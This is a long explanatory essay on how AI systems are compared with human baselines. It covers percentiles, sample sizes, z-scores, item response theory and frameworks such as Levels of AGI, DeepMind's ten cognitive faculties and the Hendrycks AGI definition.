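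Most skills have no licence, so testers rely on job titles, degrees or employers instead. They can at least report which of these they used. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state how many people took part in any human baseline and what qualifications they had. Developers must also disclose, for example, if all the experts came from one research group. Reports on other kinds of test often give much less information. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that only 49 included a human baseline. Of those 49, one mentioned a time limit for the people and one mentioned their screen resolution.

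Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI researchers often compare AI with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They propose the whole world's population as a common reference. Nobody can test a fair sample of it, so they give language models a test question, a description of the people who tried it and the share who got it right. The models then estimate the share of all people who would get it right, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and language. On academic questions, the world's population would probably set a lower bar than a sample of students, since many adults have had little schooling or have forgotten much of it.

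To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave the models results from one subgroup of test takers and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroups' own unadjusted results were off by about 7. The method did much worse on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, where the average error was 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions also correlated less closely with the true results (around 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted results did (about 0.83). Romero and colleagues expect better models to close the gap, but so far errors have grown with cultural distance, where the method would be most useful.

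### When people work with AI

People's skills also change over time, and many skilled people now use AI in their work. Suppose a system scores 1.28 standard deviations above the average of its comparison group, which puts it at the 90th percentile. If new tools then raise everyone else's score by one standard deviation, the unchanged system falls to the 61st percentile and from Expert to Competent. Something similar happened to AlphaFold3 in 2024, when every human team in the protein-folding contest could use it.

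Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people who set a human baseline should have AI tools. The 2026 framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for giving them the same tools as the AI systems. In *TasteVal*, the experts had the same AI programming assistant as the systems under test and the same limits on time and computing power, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This keeps slow typing and clumsy code from affecting the comparison, so it isolates the judgement that the test is meant to measure. The same approach would be harder to apply to a whole job, such as a lawyer's, where there is no clear line between the skill and the tools.

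Giving people and an AI system the same tools doesn't always make test conditions equal, either. Martínez notes that people take the bar exam without books, while GPT-4 had absorbed so much text in training that it was effectively taking an open-book exam. Letting human candidates use a law library might be fairer, but the existing percentile charts wouldn't apply, because they describe people who took the exam without one.

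Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI* that no machine could ever be better than people if people may use any technology they can build. People could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task.

Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system must also be much faster, perhaps by a factor of ten. They specify 2010 technology so that the experts could not build a superintelligence within the ten years and use it to solve the problem. They also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it made no difference to its performance, but rejected this partly because it might set the bar much higher if people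 could keep improving their own abilities with AI.

Fixing a date keeps the standard constant, so a claim made in 2026 would mean the same as one made in 2036. But nobody can recruit ten thousand experts from 2010, so the standard works only as a thought experiment. It is also less useful to an employer, who wants to know whether a system outperforms today's staff using today's software. Genewein and colleagues apply the date only to superintelligence. They set AGI at roughly the median of "today's humans", so that threshold can still change over time.

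### Specialists or everyone

The best argument for comparing AI with skilled adults is that they would usually do the work otherwise. Someone deciding whether to let an AI system draft a contract would otherwise hire a lawyer, not an adult picked at random. Beating the average adult at a specialised task can also be trivial. Safety testers often worry that a model could replace an expert, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* treats expert performance as often the most informative baseline for chemical and biological tasks.

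*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives two reasons for preferring a broad sample of adults with an upper secondary education. Sampling widely helps cover the full range of human ability. Choosing adults with this education makes the results more relevant to real-world situations, which call for knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling. A broad sample is also practical, because testers can use one group for every task without deciding each time who is skilled, and a percentile then refers to the same people throughout.

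A broad comparison group is poorly suited to rating specialised skills. Suppose one person in a sample of 200 reads X-rays professionally. A system that reads them better than the other 199 people, but worse than the professional, is at the 99.5th percentile. It would look Exceptional even though it had not matched the only specialist in the sample. The problem is smaller for general abilities such as attention and memory, which every adult uses and which the 2026 framework is designed to test.

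The two standards are easy to confuse, even within one company. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, described AGI as "median human-level on most 'cognitive' tasks" and equated this with Competent AGI in Levels of AGI. But Competent refers to the median skilled adult. If the top fifth of adults count as skilled, the median skilled adult is 1.28 standard deviations above the median adult. A system could therefore match the median human on a task and still fall well short of the Competent level.

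Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a position between the two by using a "well-educated adult" as their standard. They count abilities that such people frequently have, not the combined expertise of all of them. They call AI that meets this standard human-level AI, and distinguish it from "economy-level AI", which would have the specialised know-how that a whole economy uses. A standard based on skilled adults is closer to economy-level AI, because it compares a system with lawyers in law, programmers in programming and translators in translation, and no single person has all those skills.

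A common complaint is that some definitions of AGI would exclude most humans. If AGI must do whatever any human can do, it needs Einstein's abilities, and almost everyone alive would not qualify. The Levels of AGI have a milder version of this problem. A good lawyer might be Expert at law but no better than an unskilled adult at most other specialised work. If most of the tasks in the test were specialised, the lawyer's overall rating would be Emerging, the same as the chatbots of 2023.

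Using everyday tasks would help only partly, because few people are above average at nearly everything. If ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 100 would beat the median on nine or more of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be larger but still a minority. Critics conclude that any definition of general intelligence should at least include the average person, since people are the standard example of it.

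Defenders of a demanding standard reply that much of what people expect or fear from AGI, such as rapid scientific progress, depends on work that most humans can't do. A definition that the average person meets may describe general intelligence correctly but be of little use for predicting when those effects will arrive. One compromise is to compare a system with the median person after suitable training, such as a month of practice at the task. A chess system would then be compared with people who had learned the game, but it wouldn't have to play like a grandmaster. However, testers would have to train their volunteers first, and a month is enough to learn chess but not to become a lawyer.

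## What a percentile can and cannot show

Once testers have chosen the people to compare a system with, a percentile is easy to understand. Someone who knows nothing about translation tests can understand "better than 90 of every 100 translators". A percentile also puts different tasks on one scale. Readers can compare a chess rating of 2500 with an exam mark of 44 by looking at the percentage of people who score below each. The Levels of AGI depend on this, since the overall level combines tasks with different scoring rules.

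### Order without distance

A percentile gives a system's rank among skilled adults but not the differences in ability between ranks. If ability follows a normal curve, Competent covers 1.28 standard deviations and Expert 1.04. The best of 100,000 skilled people would typically be a little over four standard deviations above the average, so Exceptional would cover about twice the range of Expert. Superhuman starts above the best person and has no upper limit.

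Real scores can be much less regular. Utah Valley University lists the lowest score at each percentile on its two 2025 maths exams, both scored out of 150.

| Percentile | Junior exam | Senior exam |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 30 | 38 |
| 90th | 44 | 54 |
| 95th | 68 | 61 |
| 99th | 135 | 84 |

On the junior exam, 14 points separate the 50th percentile from the 90th, and another 91 separate the 90th from the 99th. On the senior exam, those gaps are 16 and 30 points, so percentiles don't convert to points at a fixed rate. A system could triple its junior exam score from 44 to 132 and still be Expert, while a system at the 50th percentile would need just four more points to reach the 70th.

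Chess has a measure of the distance between players, the Elo rating. A player rated d points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. The expected score is 64 per cent of the available points with a 100-point lead and 91 per cent with a 400-point lead. According to ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players*, there were about 297,000 active rated players in June 2026. The top ten averaged 2778 and the top hundred 2683, a difference that gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 63 per cent. Both groups are above the 99.9th percentile. The Exceptional level would include nearly 3,000 players, from the world champion down to players the champion would usually beat.

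The gap between people and machines is wider still. Magnus Carlsen led the human rankings in December 2026 with 2804 (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). The month before, CCRL, a group that tests chess programs, rated Stockfish at about 3650. At face value, the difference means that Carlsen would score less than one point in 100 games. The exact figure is doubtful, because the programs earn their ratings by playing each other. Pohl (2026), in *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, argues that programs this strong no longer have "realistic" Elo numbers, and calls his own unit "Celo", for computer Elo. Ratings also differ from list to list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 points for one chess variant and 3829 for another.

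Once an AI system outperforms every human, a percentile can't show how large its lead is or whether that lead has changed. In September 2026 the Stockfish team released version 19, which is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18. In games between the two, version 19 wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. Both versions beat every human player, so both are Level 5.

Ignoring distance does make a percentile more stable, because distances depend on how testers keep score. The 16 programs on Pohl's list span 209 points. When he rescored the same 120,000 games in pairs, the span grew to 519 points, but the first eleven programs stayed in the same order, so a percentile would hardly have changed.

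### How many people a percentile needs

Suppose a system beats 45 of 50 experts. That puts it at the 90th percentile of the sample, which would make it Expert, but another 50 experts might be stronger or weaker. The 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson's formula) for the share of all such experts it would beat runs from about 79 to 96 per cent, so the system could be Competent or Expert. If it beat 360 of 400, the interval would shrink to 87 to 93 per cent, which still includes both levels.

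Small samples are even less informative near the top. A randomly chosen expert has a 1 in 100 chance of being above the true 99th percentile, so a sample of 50 has only about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^50) of including anyone above it. Testers need 299 experts for a 95 per cent chance.

The same arithmetic gives the smallest random sample that could establish each level. With the sample sizes in the table, a system that was only at the threshold would do this well less than 5 per cent of the time.

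| Level | People needed if the system beats them all | People needed if it loses to one |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 5 | 8 |
| Expert | 29 | 46 |
| Exceptional | 299 | 473 |
| Superhuman | Everyone | Not possible |

Beating all 50 experts would show only that the system is probably above the 94th percentile.

No sample of people can show that a system has reached Level 5. A system that beats 1,000 randomly chosen people could still be worse than 0.3 per cent of humanity, or about 24 million people. Comparing it with the best person in the sample doesn't help much, because that person's score depends on how many people took part. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 50 people averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* considers requiring a system to match the highest human score in the sample, but notes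 that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. It also says that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. Chess avoids the problem because its best players are known and compete in public, but few other skills have a world ranking.

Under the framework, testers should report the uncertainty in their results. The three main sources it lists are the quality of the tasks, whether the tasks measure the intended ability, and the randomness of AI output. The list omits the size of the human sample, which can matter as much as any of these for a claim about the 99th percentile.

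### The z-score shortcut

Testers can avoid recruiting hundreds of people if they are willing to assume a shape for the distribution of human scores. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, show how to do this with just two numbers about people, the average and the standard deviation. Their formula rearranges the one Martínez used for the bar exam, to give the system's distance from the human average in standard deviations (its z-score):

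z = (x − μ)/σ

Here x is the system's score, and μ and σ describe the people. A system far beyond people can produce an enormous z-score, and on a task that no human can do at all, σ is zero and the formula breaks down. They therefore clip the result to a range from −C to C:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

They suggest C = 3 as an example and acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. Testers could instead set it at the 99th or 99.9th percentile (about 2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations), or use a method based on medians, which extreme scores affect less.

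The worked example compares two Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics exam for students who did well in an earlier contest. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The last column below gives the percentile for each z-score, assuming a normal curve.

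| Test | Model | Human average | Standard deviation | Model's score | z-score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 97.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 | 98.9 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 15.4 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 | 68.2 |

On the grid, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be Expert at the exam and Emerging at the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro would be just short of Exceptional at the exam and Competent at the puzzles. Morris and colleagues present the figures to illustrate the method, not to endorse the two benchmarks, and use the z-scores mainly to calculate how uneven a model's abilities are. The method is also practical, because average scores are much easier to find than complete records of individual scores.

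### What the formula does with a perfect score

In the example, even a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is too low to rate Exceptional. It gives z = (100 − 64.2)/22.8 = 1.57, or about the 94th percentile, and a system would need an impossible 117 per cent to reach that level. A perfect AIME score of 15 gives z = (15 − 6.24)/3.5 = 2.50, or the 99.4th percentile. This is just high enough for Exceptional, which requires about 14.4 out of 15. Clipping at 3 has no effect on either test, because no possible score is 3 standard deviations from the average.

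LLM Stats' *AIME 2025* lists GPT-5.2 Pro with a perfect score, so any stronger system would get the same 2.50. The 113 models on its list average 79 per cent, which would put the average model at about the 95th percentile of the students.

The normal curve also fits the exam poorly at the bottom. Scores are whole numbers from 0 to 15, according to the encyclopedia article *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, but a normal curve with this mean and standard deviation puts nearly 4 per cent of students below zero. The curve may still be a reasonable guide near the middle, where the mean of 6.24 is close to the median of 6, but the upper levels depend on the ends of the curve.

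The puzzle figures have a more serious fault. They come from *H-ARC* (2024), for which LeGris, Vong and colleagues recruited 946 online workers to attempt puzzles from the harder of two sets of 400. They calculated the share of people who solved each puzzle within three attempts, then averaged those shares across the puzzles. The standard deviation of 22.8 points therefore appears to measure how much the puzzles differ in difficulty, but the formula requires the variation in people's ability, which could be larger or smaller.

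Other figures in the study suggest that participants' scores varied more. Of the participants, 33.8 per cent solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7 per cent solved none. Whatever the others scored, those two shares imply a standard deviation between people of at least 33 points. With that value, a perfect score would be no higher than about the 86th percentile, which is only Competent. Counting people directly puts a perfect system lower still, at the 66th percentile, because it would beat 66.2 per cent of participants and tie with the rest. The same perfect performance is therefore at the 94th, 86th or 66th percentile, depending on the calculation.

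### Luck, effort and second attempts

The 66th percentile is probably too low, because most participants tried only five puzzles. Someone who can solve 64 per cent of such puzzles will get five out of five about 11 per cent of the time. Some of the people who tied with the perfect system would have scored below it if they had tried all 400.

Whenever each person takes a short test only once, luck spreads out the human scores and makes a strong system look closer to average. Suppose a system's true ability is 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, which puts it at the 99th percentile. If luck adds a spread of 0.75 standard deviations to people's scores, the total spread grows to √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25. On the test, the system is then only 2.33/1.25 = 1.86 standard deviations above average, at the 97th percentile, and drops from Exceptional to Expert. This assumes that testers average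 the system's score over many runs, because the score from a single run would also include luck.

People also improve when they can try again. In LeGris and colleagues' study, they learned after each attempt whether it was right, and could then submit a different answer. Putting the results for one, two and three attempts into the z-score formula, with the spread that the study gives for each, produces these percentiles:

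| Attempts allowed | Human average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 38th | 88th |
| Two | 60.2% | 20th | 74th |
| Three | 64.2% | 15th | 68th |

These percentiles rely on the faulty standard deviation, so they show only how sensitive the result is to the number of attempts people get. Gemini 3 Pro is close to the Expert level if people get one attempt and well short of it if they get three. A fair comparison has to give people and models the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

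The 242 of 946 participants who left before finishing add further uncertainty. The human average falls to 55.9 per cent if they would have failed all their remaining puzzles, and rises to 68.9 per cent if they would have solved them all. Gemini 3 Pro ranks at the 80th percentile in the first case and the 61st in the second, although LeGris and colleagues consider both cases somewhat unrealistic. They also warn that the average reflects what an internet worker typically does at a given rate of pay. Participants received $10, plus a possible $1 bonus for one correct and adequately explained answer, and people with more at stake might have tried harder.

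### When many people reach the top

A test's ceiling can make a percentile ambiguous even when testers have everyone's scores. In May 2025, 267,690 students took the American AP Statistics exam, and 17.0 per cent got the highest of its five grades, according to College Board's *AP Statistics Student Score Distributions* (2025). A system with the top grade would do at least as well as every student but better than only 83 per cent of them. If a percentile is the share of people who score lower, the system is at the 83rd percentile and rates as Competent. If testers also count half of the ties, it is at the 91.5th and rates as Expert.

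Estimating the percentile from a z-score does not solve this. The average grade was 2.92 and the standard deviation 1.41, so the top grade has a z-score of 1.48. On a normal curve, that would be the 93rd percentile, ten points higher than the direct count.

A harder exam can have the same problem further up. In the 2025 AMC 12A, one of the contests students take to qualify for AIME, the cut-off for the highest award was a perfect 150, according to Random Math's *2025–26 AIME Qualifying Thresholds Released*. The award is for scores in the top 1 per cent, according to Areteem, which runs courses for these contests. A system with full marks would only just reach that group, and no score could show that it was better than the students in it. Finer scoring would help with AP Statistics, where one grade covers students with different marks, but the AMC 12A would need harder questions.

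### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Statisticians have a partial remedy for some of these problems, called item response theory. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question (or "item") together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* suggests it as a more sophisticated alternative to adding up task scores. In the simplest version, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

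P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88 per cent when it is two units higher. The formula has the same form as the one for Elo ratings, with a question in place of the opponent.

This helps when people answer different questions, as they did in the puzzle study. Suppose one person solves four of five easy puzzles with a difficulty of −1, and another solves three of five hard ones with a difficulty of 1. The first person has the better raw score, but the ability estimates that best fit these results are about 0.4 for the first and 1.4 for the second, so the second ranks higher. With only five answers each, both estimates are very uncertain, but the model can calculate how uncertain they are. It gives the distances between abilities as well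 as their order, so testers can see whether a system is barely above the 99th percentile or far beyond it.

Testers using item response theory still need questions hard enough for the system to get some wrong. If the system answers every question correctly, its best-fitting ability is infinite, because a higher ability (θ) always makes a perfect score more likely. Testers also still need a sample of people to turn an ability into a percentile, and the sample has to be as large as it would be without the theory unless they assume a shape for the distribution of ability.

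The simple model also assumes that each question has the same difficulty for people and machines. LeGris and colleagues describe a puzzle that nearly everyone solved within two attempts but that the leading language-model systems in their 2024 comparison failed. No single value of b fits both results. Testers could estimate separate difficulties for people and machines, but doing so for every question would leave the two sets of abilities without a shared scale. To keep one, they need some questions that are equally hard for both, and a system's estimated ability then depends on which questions they choose.

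## Choosing the tasks

A percentile describes performance on particular tasks, so a system's level also depends on which tasks the testers choose. A general rating would ideally use a fair sample of all the mental tasks people do, but nobody has a complete list to sample from. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris and colleagues describe what a benchmark for their scale would need but do not provide one.

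### Requirements for the missing benchmark

Morris and colleagues envision a benchmark that would cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity. They put special weight on metacognition. A general system must learn new skills because no developer can prepare it for every use. It must also ask for help when it needs it, which testers can partly check by comparing its predictions of its own performance with its actual results. They add theory of mind, the ability to work out what people think and want, because a system that misreads its users can't reliably do what they ask.

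Some of the tasks would be open-ended or interactive, and people would have to judge the results. Morris and colleagues expect such tasks to resemble real life more closely than conventional AI benchmarks or adapted intelligence tests do. But the percentile would then depend partly on the judges, as it does for drawings.

*Levels of AGI* also proposes a "living benchmark", with an agreed way to add tasks, since a fixed list could never include everything a general system might do. Genewein and colleagues give another reason to keep adding tasks. Many benchmarks soon saturate, meaning the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. But every new task needs new human scores. It takes at least 299 skilled people to establish the Exceptional level on one task, so ten new specialised tasks could require nearly 3,000 more volunteers.

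Morris and colleagues also left open whether people may use tools, which they think could depend on the task, and whether to test dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry. They lean towards testing these abilities because most also have good uses, but they would do so in an isolated environment. A public test could give malicious developers something to train for.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

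In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included three of the original Levels authors published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Instead of listing jobs or school subjects, they drew on psychology and neuroscience to divide human thinking into ten faculties:

- Perception: taking in images, sound and text
- Generation: producing text, speech and actions
- Attention: focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions
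- Learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills
- Memory: keeping track of information over time
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- Metacognition: knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- Executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches
- Problem solving: finding solutions in a particular field
- Social cognition: interpreting social situations and responding appropriately

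The last two combine several of the others. Each faculty also has narrower parts. Memory, for example, includes discarding outdated information and remembering to buy milk when you get to the shop. The team calls the list a starting point and expects AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit it.

The list omits speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but the team wants testers to measure it separately. The list also omits creativity, which Morris and colleagues had asked for. The team doubts that anyone can score creativity objectively and prefers to test abilities that contribute to it, such as flexible thinking.

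The evaluation has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and broad sample of adults.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. Each faculty needs tasks that isolate it, so that a low score points to a weakness in that faculty. The tasks should also vary in format and difficulty, and the team wants outsiders to check both the tasks and the results.

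The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers can't see them or train on them. Otherwise a system could score well on a reasoning task by remembering the answer. Keeping tasks hidden is difficult when outsiders test a company's private model, because they normally have to send the company their questions. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in August that uses cryptography to hide outside tests from the developer. Its partners include the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The first model to be tested is a small one, a version of Gemini Flash Lite.

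*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes three hypothetical profiles. A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real situations. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many of them. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though the team would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions. A system at the 99th percentile on nine faculties but the 40th on attention would fit the first profile, so a single weakness counts for more here than under the "most tasks" rule in the Levels of AGI.

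The team would test whole systems, including their tools and built-in instructions, rather than the underlying model alone, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and a bare model may behave differently from the product people use. But the score then depends partly on the harness, the software around the model. The team compares this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. Web search can also turn a test of historical memory into a test of searching.

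The harness, the setup in which a model is tested, can make a large difference to its score. ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems into interactive puzzles without telling them the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a special setup, about 30 points more than with the standard one. *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026) describes a similar case with a benchmark from Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests. An AI company objected to its model's result, reran the test with a feature that condenses long conversations, and got a substantially better score. A level is hard to interpret unless the tester reports the full setup as well as the model's name.

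### What the Kaggle contest produced

The framework did not include a finished set of tests. DeepMind and Kaggle offered $200,000 in prizes for new benchmarks in the five areas where they saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June, according to the announcement of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*.

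Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, one of its two creators, describes two sets of games. In one set, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a good player may need to abandon the farm. In one run, the model Claude Haiku wrote that committing to the farm had been a critical mistake, then carried on building it. In the other set, the player fights simple battles and has to discover which creatures beat which.

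Five people tried the battle games and found them trivial. This is useful evidence of a gap between people and some models, but it can't support a percentile above the Competent level.

The same pair also entered a benchmark for metacognition. For this, zxsimon favoured bets over asking a model how confident it is, because a stated confidence may have no effect on what the model does. Suppose a model wins $1 for a right answer, loses $3 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it declines. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p is above 75 per cent. So a model that answers is acting as if it is at least 75 per cent sure, provided it is trying to maximise its winnings.

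The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the four $25,000 grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints that another winning entry was obviously AI-written. If the complaints are right, they raise doubts about how carefully the judges checked the entries, though they don't show that the benchmark itself is bad.

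DeepMind does not appear to have published human baselines for the ten faculties since then, or a profile of any real system. It released another benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Kelly (2026) presents it as a test of reliability. It has 544 simple questions in groups of four variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private.

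*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right on a single try. They averaged only 85.6 per cent on the main measure, which requires a model to get all four variants right on repeated attempts. Such lapses matter in longer jobs because a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will fail more than half of all 23-step jobs.

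The exam is criterion-referenced, so it doesn't supply the missing baselines. But it comes close to the living benchmark that Morris and colleagues wanted, because a public contest is collecting everyday questions that models still get wrong. The contest is open until 15 December.

### Ten domains and a score of 57 per cent

In October 2025, five months before DeepMind's framework appeared, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a different set of ten abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory from more than a century of test results using factor analysis, which identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

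One standard list, by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, contains 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains. They turn the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that matches a well-educated adult in all of them scores 100 per cent. They gave these scores to two OpenAI models, one from 2023 and one from 2025:

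| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points, 19 of them in reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which includes remembering a user's preferences and recalling the gist of a story.

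The total is a share of the available points, not a percentile. Testers award the points for many small abilities. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth two points each. Its questions range from what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete to the role of Iran's Guardian Council. There is no fixed set of questions, and anyone can check the abilities by hand using the best tests available at the time. This helps keep the definition current, but two testers could give the same system different scores.

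Hendrycks and colleagues don't appear to have scored any later models. Their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relied on their published scores. The 57 per cent figure therefore measures a 2025 model and is weak evidence about systems such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the definition a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects that, by weighting abilities equally, it treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed and nothing on memory storage still gets nine points for speed, although it may be unable to retain anything between sessions. Reynolds doubts that such a system could count as generally intelligent.

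Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth. The objection applies less to their threshold for AGI, because only 100 per cent counts and a system with no points for memory storage can't get above 90. It applies more to intermediate scores, because 57 per cent could describe a system with moderate abilities everywhere or one with great strengths and a serious gap.

The weights also depend on how one divides the abilities. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two, which gives long-term memory a fifth of the total weight. Merging the two, to leave nine equally weighted domains, would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 61 per cent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-analyses the same results to question the use of a simple average.

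Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in borrowing an established theory, because the people proposing the definition can't revise the theory to suit themselves. But they still decide how to adapt the human tests, how to weight the domains and what kind of memory a system may use. The DeepMind team cites the Hendrycks definition as an example of work that doesn't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lacks robust comparisons with people. DeepMind's own list has separate entries for metacognition, attention and social cognition, but the team has so far only planned its comparisons with people.

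### Abilities, practical skills or real use

Both frameworks test mental abilities. Testers could instead choose practical skills, such as drafting a contract, or study what happens when people use a system in their own work.

| What testers measure | What they can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Which ability is weak, and perhaps why a system fails | Whether its strengths add up to useful work |
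| Practical skills | Whether it can do a recognisable piece of work | The cause of a failure, and skills that nobody has written a test for |
| Real use | What people get from it under ordinary conditions | What it could do with a better interface or more practised users |

A system that drafts a bad contract may not know the law, may have lost track of an earlier clause, or may have planned the document poorly. Tests of separate abilities could help identify the cause. But a system could pass all of these tests and still draft bad contracts, which is why *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says they can't replace tests of the work a system will do.

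Tests of practical skills depend heavily on who writes them. Kang and Aaron describe a wastewater engineer in Turkey with 20 years of experience who knew of fatal accidents after people failed to follow safety procedures. The engineer used knowledge that isn't on the web to build a benchmark testing whether AI could help prevent such accidents. An AI researcher would be unlikely to think of that test, or to know which mistakes are dangerous. Any collection of practical tasks will probably favour work that AI researchers and programmers know well, unless people from other occupations contribute.

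Studies of real use, like the medical one by Bean and colleagues, can reveal problems that the other methods miss. But they are slow, and the system may have changed by the time they finish. They also don't fit the Levels of AGI well, because the Levels rate a system's potential rather than how people use it.

Practical skills are the most natural choice for a scale based on skilled adults. Testers can find wastewater engineers and compare a system with them, but there is no equivalent group of people skilled at paying attention.

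### Whether human tests work on machines

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists can use a short test to estimate a broad ability because they have tested many people and found that those who do well on it also tend to do well on related tasks. The same pattern may not hold in AI systems. For example, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would suggest severe amnesia in a person.

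Morris and colleagues allow for tests based on psychological theories but want researchers to check first whether these suit computers. A task can measure something different in a machine than in a person. A spelling test, for example, mostly measures a person's knowledge of words. But a language model receives text in chunks that often contain several letters, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* cites trouble with spelling as a sign that this process loses information. The model's spelling mistakes may therefore reflect how it receives text more than its knowledge of language.

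It is also unclear whether the scores predict anything useful. Decades of research link people's test results to their success at work, but there is little comparable evidence for language models, as zxsimon points out, and this applies to Turn Bench as well. The DeepMind team also acknowledges that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to practical work. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) compares models' confidence with their accuracy, but Oliveira says that the probe is not a validated scale of metacognition.

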